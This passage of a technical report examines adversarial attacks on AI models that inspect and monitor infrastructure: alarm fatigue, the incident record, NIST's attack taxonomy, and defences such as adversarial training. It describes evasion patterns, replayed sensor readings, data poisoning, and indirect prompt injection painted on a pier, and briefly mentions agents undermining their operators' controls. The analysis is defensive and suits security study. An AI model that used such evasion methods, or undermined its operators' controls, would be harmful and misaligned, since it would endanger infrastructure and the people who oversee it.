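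That first review took about four hours, or eight seconds per candidate. At the same speed, the 2,320 alarms in the invented survey would take about five hours instead of 77, so the damage from a flood of alarms depends heavily on how fast people can dismiss them. Eight seconds may not be long enough to judge each candidate. Bartczak and colleagues had not yet compared their results with the bridge's latest conventional inspection report, so nobody knows how many real defects the reviewers rejected. The model's recall was only 0.42 on 18 photographs that the team had labelled by hand.

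Merging also changes the effect of joint errors. Suppose the 19,600 clean frames in the invented survey show 4,900 sound spots, four times each. A 10 per cent false-alarm rate would flag 1,685 of these spots at least once if errors were independent, but only 490 if all four frames of a spot were always wrong together. Joint errors help an attacker hide defects, but after merging they reduce the number of false alarms.

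Bartczak and colleagues suggest filtering candidates by criteria that include the number of viewpoints. If the operator required alarms in at least two of the four frames, independent false alarms would remain at only 256 spots, but a fixed pattern that causes a false alarm in every frame would still pass the filter. The rule would also make defects easier to hide, because a defect would stay hidden even if the attack failed in one frame. The independent hiding attack would then conceal 65 defects instead of 24.

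### Alarm fatigue, automation bias and needless shutdowns

People who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them or dismiss them without checking properly, which is known as alarm fatigue. CISA's joint guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that alarm errors increase operators' mental load, distract them and can lead to further human error, but it doesn't estimate how common this is.

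Military analysts expect an enemy to exploit the same weakness. In the RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues write that decoys could overwhelm the people who review a model's detections until they have to ignore the system. They left this kind of attack for future work, so it remains a prediction. The attack on a water-plant detector that made seven in eight alarms false shows that an attacker can create the conditions for alarm fatigue, but not how real operators would behave after a week of such alarms.

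Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated answer too readily. It does most harm when the model misses a defect and reports nothing, because the inspector then has no flagged image to question. CISA warns that staff who rely too much on AI can miss safety information that the AI has missed, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment without it. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in. An attacker could exploit fatigue first and then bias. Many false alarms might lead an operator to raise the alarm threshold, and a later attack to hide a defect would then need a smaller perturbation.

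When a model only gives advice, a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary review or site visit. The disruption is much greater when the alarm automatically stops a machine, or when staff close a bridge as a precaution while they wait for an engineer. CISA says alarm errors can cause unnecessary downtime and even safety incidents. In its fictional example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, a wrong prediction could lead the owner to replace equipment too early. False alarms in that example must therefore be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

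### What limits the harm, and when it fails

Slow deterioration gives an operator more than one chance to find a defect. If a defect takes six years to grow from visible to dangerous and the drone flies every two years, a later survey can still catch what one survey missed. Editing one year's files therefore hides defects only until the next flight, but a pattern left on the pier may hide them on every flight. Suppose the hiding attack continues through two surveys. If all errors are independent, the number of defects missed both times falls from 24 to about 6. If the pattern works on the same 70 defects each time, the number stays at 70, and engineers have two clean surveys as false reassurance. The defects may eventually outgrow the pattern, or rain may ruin it, but neither is a planned safeguard.

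Delay gives much less protection in a plant, where a pump can overfill a tank long before the next scheduled inspection.

Human reviewers are good at removing false alarms if they have time. They can do little against a hiding attack when they see only what the model flags. To catch hidden faults, they need evidence that did not pass through the model. CISA suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as voltage readings, temperature or vibration sensors, or their own senses. For example, a technician may hear a bearing grinding when the monitor has missed the fault.

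Independent safety systems can limit physical damage even if the model and its operators are both wrong. A pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of the model's output, and a separate float switch can stop a pump before a tank overflows. But if the pump's shutoff relies on the same level reading as the model, an attacker who falsifies that reading defeats both. CISA also warns that attackers may manipulate AI systems to bypass functional safety measures, which protect people and property from physical harm.

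Bridges generally have no device that trips when a crack lengthens, so only the structure's spare strength and the next effective inspection limit the harm from a hidden defect. Attacks that hide defects are therefore the greater worry for structures that people inspect only occasionally. For a plant that shuts down automatically, a false alarm can be the more immediate problem.

### Whether attackers would bother

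All these figures assume that somebody carries out the attack, and many security researchers doubt that anyone would. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out that most research on defences assumed an attacker who starts with a given image and may change it only slightly, a rule real attackers do not have to follow. In their best-known example, making a subtle pattern for a stop sign that fools a self-driving car takes effort and expertise, and the pattern may not work on the car's actual model. Knocking the sign over works in any light and from any angle, and it already happens by accident. Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method four years earlier, co-wrote the paper.

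"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling case. In infrastructure inspection, a contractor who wants a bad weld to pass both the model and an engineer's spot check can fool both by photographing a good weld and labeling it as the bad one. A perturbation becomes attractive only if the utility can verify where each photograph was taken.

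*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) supports the same view with evidence from industry. A cybersecurity company gave the researchers data from a working detector of phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

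The company supplied only the cases in which its detector was unsure, so these findings would not include an attack that left the detector confidently wrong. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Their economic argument is more persuasive, because a real attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Someone who wants to harm a utility can cut a cable or steal a password. Zhang and colleagues similarly concluded that, for military systems, attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge and cheaper alternatives often exist.

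Yet their own experiment suggests that attackers may need only modest knowledge of the system. They attacked a small network that classified 73 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. A white-box attacker reduced this to 8 per cent, and a black-box attacker with neither the training data nor the right network design still reduced it to 18 per cent. This was a toy model under digital attack, and commercial systems may be harder to fool. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query-based attacks work less well against real cloud services than the published success rates of over 95 per cent suggest.

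Attacks on models can also be cheap. A report from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes tape on a stop sign as a $1.50 investment that could paralyse a city's traffic if someone repeated it at the largest junctions. That price leaves out the expertise needed to design the pattern, but an attacker can reuse the pattern once it is designed. Knocking over a hundred signs takes a hundred times the effort of knocking over one, and people soon notice.

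Attackers don't always need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could search by trial and error instead. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against models that detect network intrusions, but describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as trivially easy to generate. In the water-plant experiments, flat lines and replayed readings were enough to keep several detectors from raising an alarm. The sceptics may therefore be right about gradient attacks, but operators still face cruder forms of evasion.

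Gilmer and colleagues concede that an attacker can gain from being less noticeable, because the attack may be easier to deny or take longer to discover. This matters little to most vandals, but more to an intruder who is already changing a process and wants to avoid triggering an alarm, or to a contractor whose income depends on avoiding scrutiny.

### The record of real incidents

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. Some of the database's reports about adversarial examples describe research, such as Hackread's *'Optical Adversarial Attack' uses low-cost projector to trick AI* (2021), which covers a demonstration by researchers at Purdue University. Another report in the database describes how stickers or spray paint made a classifier mistake a stop sign for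 a speed limit sign.

The other main source is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It held 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In one, *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a red team (testers who act as attackers) obtained a model and its data, prepared adversarial inputs offline and used them to evade the live system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed alleged real-world cases, mostly from ATLAS, and objected that academics had carried out some of them without malice and that others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal.

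Criminals have attacked models for money. MITRE (2023) cites an adversarial attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million. The case shows that a large enough reward can attract attackers, though hiding a cracked insulator does not earn them money as identity fraud does.

There is no publicly confirmed case of someone using an adversarial input to harm infrastructure through a model that inspects or monitors it. This suggests such attacks are rare, but the record is too thin to show that they do not happen. For *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues could find only 32 AI security incidents of any kind, and they found that published accounts often omit crucial information about the company and its AI.

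A successful hiding attack would also be unusually hard to recognise. The defect might be found years later, after the operator has deleted the photographs, and investigators could blame ordinary model error, since the model misses some defects anyway. False-alarm attacks should leave more evidence because people examine the flagged images, but a reviewer with eight seconds per image will probably attribute a strange one to dirt or a spider web.

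On present evidence, a saboteur seems unlikely to use a subtle printed pattern on a bridge. Falsified sensor readings are more plausible, because an intruder already in a plant's network can replay old data with little extra work.

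## How NIST and other authorities treat adversarial inputs as an infrastructure risk

Most of what governments have published on adversarial inputs is voluntary guidance. NIST has published a detailed, non-binding report on the attacks and their remedies, and in April 2026 it began work on guidance for critical infrastructure. Cyber security agencies from seven countries have advised plant owners on how to introduce AI safely. Starting in December 2027, European Union law will require some AI systems to be resistant to adversarial inputs.

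### How NIST classifies the attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 edition of NIST AI 100-2, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues set out a common vocabulary for attacks on AI and ways to limit them. The report treats predictive AI, which classifies inputs or estimates values, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. Crack classifiers, pump monitors and anomaly detectors are predictive, while a vision-language model that describes a bridge is generative.

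Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by whether they happen while the model is being trained or after it is deployed, and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They list three goals for attacks on predictive AI: integrity violations, which make the model produce the answer the attacker wants; availability breakdowns, which keep people from getting timely and reliable service; and privacy compromises, which reveal restricted information about the model or its training data. The table applies this scheme to attacks on inspection and monitoring.

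| Attack | Stage | Goal | NIST's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed pattern that hides a broken insulator | Deployment | Integrity | Evasion |
| Printed pattern that makes a sound insulator look broken | Deployment | Integrity | Evasion |
| Forged tank readings that keep an anomaly detector silent | Deployment | Integrity | Evasion |
| Pattern that keeps a drone's slower model busy for most of a flight | Deployment | Availability | Energy-latency attack |
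| False readings planted in data for retraining a detector | Training | Availability | Data poisoning |
| Sentence painted on a pier for a vision-language model to read | Deployment | Integrity | Indirect prompt injection |

The scheme does not distinguish attacks that hide real problems from attacks that raise false alarms. If an attacker raises false alarms so that staff will switch the monitor off, the goal is closer to an availability breakdown, even though the altered inputs are the same.

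NIST's list of attacker capabilities also has a single entry, "testing data control", for altering the inputs of a model in use. This entry covers both taping a pattern to a pier and editing photographs on the inspection workstation, so an operator who builds a threat model from NIST's scheme has to add where the attacker gains access.

Vassilev and colleagues place grey-box attackers, who know part of the system, between white-box and black-box attackers. They may know the model's structure but not its weights, or hold data similar to the training data. Many realistic attackers on infrastructure are grey-box, including an outsider who studies the public network and photographs used to build the bridge classifier.

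Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, which would take less than 17 minutes at one query a second. The low query count matters mainly to a utility that lets contractors submit images and see the model's scores.

When NIST announced the first edition of the report in January 2024, Oprea said that most of the attacks were fairly easy to mount and needed little knowledge of the system, giving poisoning as her example. The experiments on drones and water plants provide less support for her claim when it is applied to evasion, because the attacker often needs physical access, network access or a good substitute model.

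The 2025 edition discusses physical attacks, such as stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames, under white-box evasion. A year later, Xie and colleagues published flight tests that used printed umbrellas against commercial drones. The tests show that a printed pattern can also work when the attacker does not know the model's internals.

The evasion cases that Vassilev and colleagues found outside research are cruder, and none involves infrastructure. In the second half of 2020, the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, in a $2.5 million fraud.

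NIST describes an adversarial example as an input similar to the original, and a man in a wig does not fit that description. But the broader use of "evasion" suits industrial plants, where constant or replayed readings may look nothing like the true signal and still keep a detector from raising an alarm.

The NIST report uses industrial control systems as an example of poisoning. Engineers often retrain a plant's anomaly detector on recent data to keep up with drift. An attacker who controls some sensors during that period can send readings that imitate the signals of a later attack, and the retrained detector will accept those signals as normal. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as an availability attack, although the operator would experience it as a missed attack. An operator who hardens a detector against evasion therefore still has to protect the retraining data.

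Vassilev and colleagues know of no complete protection against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a generative model inside the material it processes. They suggest that designers assume such attacks are possible whenever a model handles untrusted input, which would include images of a bridge that anyone can paint on.

### What NIST says about the limits of defences

In the 2024 announcement, Vassilev said that some theoretical problems in securing AI remain unsolved, and added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil." The 2025 edition explains the reasons in detail. A utility can apply this warning to vendors' security claims when buying AI systems.

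Vassilev and colleagues name three kinds of defence that have held up against strong attacks: adversarial training; randomised smoothing, which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input; and formal verification, which proves mathematically that no change within the allowed size alters the answer. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Smoothing also lowers accuracy, and it can certify the answer for only some inputs. Verification does not yet scale to large models.

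Most other defences have done badly. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial inputs, and others who defeated 13 defences with adaptive attacks. They also cite a result by Florian Tramèr that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly. A supplier who adds an attack detector to a fragile model has therefore not solved the problem. The result does not rule out checking inputs against evidence the attacker has not touched, such as what a technician sees on a site visit.

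There is also a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Suppose crack detector A finds 90 per cent of cracks in ordinary photographs but only 20 per cent under a specified attack, while detector B finds 85 and 50 per cent. Neither is better on both measures. A third detector that finds 84 and 45 per cent is worse than B on both, so the operator can reject it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences on several qualities at once, because testing robustness alone does not show how much accuracy is lost.

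To choose between A and B, the operator has to guess how common attacks are. If a share q of cracks is under attack, A finds 90 − 70q per cent of all cracks and B finds 85 − 35q per cent. A finds more when q is below one seventh, and the record of incidents suggests that attacks are far rarer than that. But an attacker who hides one crack will choose a dangerous one, so an operator might still prefer B for the few assets where a single miss could be disastrous. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation about how much risk to accept.

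Two of their warnings matter especially for drones. Developers often quantise a model to fit it on small hardware, which means storing its weights as 8-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. The lost precision can amplify errors and make the model easier to fool, so a robustness test on the full-precision model does not show how well the compressed version on the drone would do.

Vassilev and colleagues also warn that when a model combines several kinds of input, such as ordinary and thermal photographs, altering one kind can be enough to fool it, unless the developers have made a specific effort to use the redundancy between them. Adversarial training may require too much computation to be practical as the number of combinations grows.

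The evidence is also hard to compare. The field lacks reliable benchmarks, and researchers test their defences under different assumptions. They often test their own defences against weak attacks, because seriously trying to break a new defence takes a lot of time. A buyer can learn very little from a supplier's robustness figure unless the supplier also reports the attack used, its budget and the system's accuracy on normal inputs.

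Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile because it can block many routes of attack and make attacks too difficult for most attackers. This fits the evidence that real attackers choose the easiest method that works. However, Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations that trust a model in a high-stakes setting to consider measures beyond testing. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it says supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI. The proof concerns the guardrails that screen prompts, so it does not directly apply to altered images or sensor readings.

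### A newer draft about agents

NIST released a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) on 9 November 2026. The draft keeps the title but moves to a new series of NIST publications. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agentic systems, which use a model to plan and carry out actions with software tools, and invites comments until 18 December 2026.

The draft uses "SI", short for super intelligence, where earlier editions use "AI", but both terms cover the same technology, such as crack classifiers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes the change to an executive order requiring federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

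The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, is still the one for operators to use. In mid-November 2026, NIST listed it as final and named no successor. Other recent federal work has also moved towards agents. ExecutiveGov reports ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. Such agents are very different from a model that labels photographs of concrete.

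### The risk framework and a planned infrastructure profile

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide whether to use a model despite these attacks. NIST addresses such decisions in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The framework treats security and resilience together as one trait of trustworthy AI, alongside validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. A resilient system withstands unexpected events, or at least degrades safely.

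NIST AI 100-2 takes its concepts of security, resilience and robustness from the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and measures them by risk, which combines the extent of a threat with the severity of the outcome. An easily fooled model that checks photographs for cracks is therefore a smaller risk if an engineer also looks at every photograph than if the operator deletes the ones the model did not flag.

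NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF) is voluntary and covers AI in general. According to its page, the first version is under revision. NIST applies the framework to a particular sector or use in an AI RMF profile. Sheh and Stanley (2026) announced in *Concept Note* on 7 April 2026 that NIST would develop a profile for critical infrastructure.

Sheh and Stanley list eight examples of AI systems with features that make them more trustworthy. One is a plant monitor that is "hardened against adversarial input" and that engineers watch for changes outside the conditions in which they verified it. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to stress "adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages", which would include training data collection, everyday use and retraining. They also want it to allow for old equipment and for assets spread over a wide area, such as bridges and power poles.

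The concept note is a plan, so it contains no perturbation budgets, tests or passing thresholds. It does not discuss drone inspection, and its closest example is autonomous robots and vehicles with several kinds of sensor, redundant safety systems and fail-safe controllers.

Some of the features it recommends would help less against an attacker than against ordinary faults. Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions should reveal drift, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial inputs can resemble the model's training data. They also found that using several kinds of sensor does not automatically make a model more robust. Sheh and Stanley repeatedly ask for deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same output. This makes a system easier to audit, but an altered file that fools the model once will fool it every time. The profile will need to address protection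 against attackers separately from protection against faults.

NIST is asking operators and suppliers for examples of AI in use, existing policies that need reinterpretation and gaps in current guidance. On the page for its *Concept Note*, it also invites them to join a community of interest that will comment on the work. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile, and as of June 2026 it still announced only the concept note on its framework page. NIST has changed its terminology, so searches for a draft need to include "SI" as well as "AI".

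### The cybersecurity profile

NIST is preparing another profile, which applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers how organisations can secure their own AI systems, use AI in cyber defence, and resist attackers who use AI.

An inspection model that someone might fool with altered photographs falls under securing the organisation's own systems. A water plant's anomaly detector falls under both that and cyber defence if the operator relies on it to notice intruders. An attacker who evades the detector also disables part of the plant's protection.

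Megas and colleagues organise their advice by the framework's six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An operator applying these to an inspection model would ask who is responsible for the model's errors, which inputs an outsider can reach, and how the photographs are protected between the drone and the workstation. The operator would also ask what would reveal a manipulation, who could then take the model out of use, and which assets to inspect again because the model had judged them from suspect images. The last question is easy to overlook, and answering it requires records of which image led to which verdict.

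The December 2025 profile is an initial preliminary draft. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them for an initial public draft, which would precede a final version. NIST is also developing overlays that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems and are meant to be closer to implementation than the profile.

### Advice for plants and a European duty

The joint principles that CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners published on 3 December 2025 focus on the plant rather than the AI model. The agencies ask owners to understand the risks of AI, judge whether a particular use in operational technology (OT) justifies them, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. The agencies warn of attackers, but most of their advice, such as limiting active control and checking outputs against other sources, applies whatever caused the wrong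 answer.

The joint principles complement NIST's taxonomy, and both are voluntary. In the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues show that no available defence makes a model fully reliable under attack, and the principles limit the damage a wrong answer can do to the plant. The taxonomy is more useful to an engineer deciding which attacks to test.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further by requiring high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. The article does not specify how large a perturbation a system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack, so a provider cannot use it to determine how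 robust a crack detector has to be.

The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Its preamble gives systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. A model that ranks photographs of a road bridge is harder to classify, because it does not manage the traffic on the bridge. The Act also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, provided they pose no significant risk. A supplier might claim this exemption for a model that suggests where an inspector should look, but the claim is weaker if nobody looks at the photographs the model rejects.

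The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

### What binds an operator now

None of the NIST texts is binding on utilities, and Vassilev and colleagues state that their report establishes no legal standard or requirement. However, Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that the Cyber AI Profile could become a benchmark by which regulators and plaintiffs judge whether a company took reasonable care. An operator that ignored the profile might then have to justify that decision after an accident.

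A utility and its supplier can make the guidance binding by contract. NIST added an index of attacks to the 2025 edition to help practitioners communicate consistently. Each entry has an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, so a utility could require test results for a named class of attack. It would also have to specify the perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge and access, since the same identifier covers both a faint change to an image file and a sticker on an insulator.

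Pendleton and colleagues argue that companies are adopting AI in critical infrastructure faster than anyone can protect against the risks, and that few guardrails have emerged to ensure that people understand and manage the most serious ones. They want governments and companies to apply the practices that have made earlier technologies safer to adopt. Their recommendations are mainly for American federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies. They want action soon, because changing course will become harder and much more expensive once AI is built into critical systems.

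Their criticism covers AI in infrastructure as a whole and does not establish that adversarial inputs are the most urgent part. With no confirmed attack of this kind on record, a regulator would struggle to justify an expensive robustness test for every crack classifier. The argument about timing is more convincing. A utility that is still designing an inspection system can arrange to keep every photograph at little expense, but it cannot recover deleted images later, and it may take years to replace inspectors who have left.

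## Making the model harder to fool

Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on manipulated inputs, has withstood strong attacks better than most other defences. It is difficult to use in infrastructure because developers need images of defects to manipulate, and most operators have few. Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage by creating artificial defects. Their tests on factory images give some idea of how much protection an inspection model could gain and how many real defects it might miss as a result.

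### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss on the training images. In adversarial training, developers replace each image with the most damaging version of it that the perturbation budget allows:

choose the weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images x, of the largest loss(x + δ, y; θ) for any δ within the budget ε

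Here δ is the perturbation and y is the correct label.

The weighted-sum crack detector from earlier illustrates the effect of adversarial training. An attacker could lower its score for a crack by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose training could produce either of two such detectors. Detector A uses faint texture across the whole patch, gives a certain crack a score of +0.20, and has absolute weights that sum to 20. Detector B relies on fewer pixels and gives the same crack only +0.15, but its absolute weights sum to 5. Ordinary training favours A. With a budget of four brightness steps, an attacker can lower A's score to −0.11 and B's to +0.07, so adversarial training favours B. However, B has a smaller margin on ordinary photographs, so it may miss a fainter crack that A would find.

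No formula gives the worst perturbation for a neural network, so developers attack their own model as they train it. For each batch of images, they hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on each image, often for ten steps. Then they adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the altered images, usually together with the originals. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

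Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so adding ten attack steps to every training step makes training take roughly eleven times as much computing. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* that training their detector, COBRA, on one collection of factory photographs took 95 hours with attacks and 9 hours without. The finished model runs at the same speed either way.

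### Making defects to train on

COBRA is an anomaly detector, so it learns only from pictures of undamaged items. Its main test uses MVTec AD, a public collection of more than 5,000 photographs of factory products and materials in 15 categories, including cables, screws, tiles and wood.

Researchers score such detectors by AUROC, the chance (in per cent) that a randomly chosen damaged item gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking scores 100 and guessing scores 50. In attack tests, they perturb every photograph to lower the scores of damaged items and raise those of sound ones, so a successful attack can push the AUROC far below 50. PatchCore, a widely used detector without hardening, scored 99.1 on clean MVTec photographs and 7.2 when each pixel value could change by up to two brightness steps (a budget of 2/255).

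Adversarial training on sound items alone does little to protect a model against hiding attacks, which make damaged items look sound. The developers can alter sound items to look damaged, but they have no damaged items to practice disguising. COBRA scored 57.6 on clean photographs and 10.8 under attack when Mirzaei's team trained it without artificial anomalies.

COBRA makes an artificial anomaly by applying at least two severe distortions to a picture of an undamaged item. It may cut the picture into four tiles and shuffle them, paste a piece of it in the wrong place, or blur it heavily. Some distorted pictures still look normal, so COBRA compares each one with the training photographs. If at least 5 per cent of those photographs look as unusual as the distorted picture, it distorts the picture again. Without this check, COBRA's MVTec scores fell from 89.1 to 76.0 on clean photographs and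 from 75.1 to 68.2 under attack.

Training then has to teach the model to separate undistorted pictures from distorted ones. Mirzaei and colleagues started from contrastive learning, which places two versions of the same picture close together inside the network and pushes all other pictures apart. That also pushes pictures of undamaged items away from one another, which doesn't help find damage. COBRA puts extra weight on the distance between each picture and its own distorted copy, and this change alone raised the score under attack from 58.7 to 68.2. Adding a simple classifier that labels pictures as undistorted or distorted raised it to 75.1.

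*PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) makes smaller and more realistic defects. It uses an existing image network to estimate where the object is in the picture, picks a point on the object, and distorts a tilted rectangle around that point. The rectangle is 5 to 30 per cent of the picture's width and height. Because the position of the damage is known, the software can train the model to judge each small patch of the picture separately, and these judgements also show an inspector where to look.

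PatchGuard uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and calculates its output for each patch from a weighted mix of the others. Nafez and colleagues added a term to the loss that spreads those weights over more patches, on the theory that an attacker then has to change more of the picture. The term raised the MVTec score under attack from 60.7 to 71.1 and lowered the score without an attack from 89.3 to 88.1. When they replaced the transformer with ResNet-50, a common older type of network, the score under attack was only 27.6. They had also tried adversarial training on six existing detectors, and none scored above 26.7 on MVTec under attack.

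### Which score belongs to which budget

COBRA's 75.1 and PatchGuard's 71.1 are not comparable because Mirzaei's team attacked COBRA with a budget of 2/255 and Nafez's team attacked PatchGuard with a budget of 8/255. Both teams also tested other budgets.

| Budget | COBRA, clean / attacked | PatchGuard, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.1 / 75.1 | 90.1 / 80.3 |
| 4/255 | 89.1 / 56.1 | 88.9 / 74.2 |
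| 8/255 | 89.1 / 34.2 | 88.1 / 71.1 |

PatchGuard scores higher under attack at every budget, and by a wide margin at 8/255. Part of the gap arises because Nafez's team trained a new model for each budget, whereas Mirzaei's team tested a single model against attacks that may have been larger than those it was trained for. Mirzaei's team gives the model's training budget as 4/255 in one place and 2/255 in another. A utility that hardens a model for one budget can expect much less protection against a larger perturbation.

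The averages also conceal large differences between categories. The table shows seven of the 15, including those closest to infrastructure materials.

| MVTec category | COBRA, clean | COBRA, attacked at 2/255 | PatchGuard, clean | PatchGuard, attacked at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tile | 98.8 | 78.2 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| Wood | 96.4 | 73.7 | 93.1 | 56.0 |
| Cable | 92.4 | 74.8 | 87.3 | 74.0 |
| Metal nut | 96.8 | 78.1 | 88.8 | 54.4 |
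| Screw | 74.2 | 36.4 | 55.4 | 56.6 |
| Capsule | 75.9 | 55.8 | 71.8 | 79.6 |
| Carpet | 60.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 43.2 |
| All 15 | 89.1 | 75.1 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

PatchGuard's ranking is almost perfect on clean photographs of wood but little better than guessing under attack. On cables, its score drops by only 13 points under attack. The clean score is a poor guide to the score under attack, so a utility would have to test each type of component it inspects.

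Three of the attacked scores are higher than the clean ones, which should be impossible, since an attacker could do better by leaving the photographs alone. For PatchGuard's capsules and screws, a likely reason is that the attack Nafez and colleagues describe makes damaged patches look sound and sound patches look damaged. PatchGuard scores a whole picture by its five most suspicious patches, so making the sound parts of a damaged capsule look suspicious helps the detector flag it. Someone hiding a defect would instead lower the score of every patch. Nafez and colleagues mention a more targeted attack of this sort and claim that PatchGuard resists it, but they give no scores. PatchGuard's whole-picture scores may therefore overstate its resistance to attacks that hide defects.

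That does not explain COBRA's result on carpets, because Mirzaei's team attacked the whole-picture score directly. If COBRA did no better on carpets under attack than on clean images, its average under attack would fall from 75.1 to 73.5 or lower.

MVTec contains no bridges or insulators, and the abstract of Raja's dissertation gives no scores for adversarial training on bridge inspection. The closest to an outdoor test is COBRA's result on pieces of street photographs, where the anomalies were objects such as people, bicycles and traffic signs. COBRA scored 81.7 on clean pictures and 56.2 under an attack of only 2/255.

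### What hardening costs in missed defects

Adversarial training lowered the clean MVTec score by between six and seven points for both detectors, from 95.2 to 89.1 for COBRA and from 94.7 to 88.1 for PatchGuard. Both teams call the loss acceptable, but it looks larger when counted in defects.

Suppose the anomaly scores of sound and damaged items follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of sound items raise an alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 94.7 would then find about 74 per cent of defects, and one with 88.1 would find about 51 per cent. PatchGuard, which scores 71.1 under attack, would find about 20 per cent. PatchCore, which scores 99.1 on clean photographs, would find about 96 per cent of defects in them but virtually none under attack.

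On these rough figures, PatchGuard would find more defects overall than PatchCore only if attackers had altered the pictures of more than two-thirds of the defects. As in the earlier comparison of two crack detectors, an operator might still accept the loss for a few critical assets. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so a utility would need to repeat the calculation with its own photographs.

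### Hardening a detector that has only four pictures

Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, study a case closer to that of a utility with very few photographs of a new type of component. They don't retrain the main network, which avoids most of the computation that adversarial training requires.

Their detector uses DINOv2, a large public image network that already produces a numerical description of each small patch of a picture. The operator supplies four photographs of sound items, and the software stores the descriptions of all their patches. It then compares each patch of a new photograph with the most similar stored patch. The score for the whole picture is the average distance for the 1 per cent of patches that differ most from their closest match. This simple method scored 97.5 on clean MVTec photographs, better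 than COBRA or PatchGuard.

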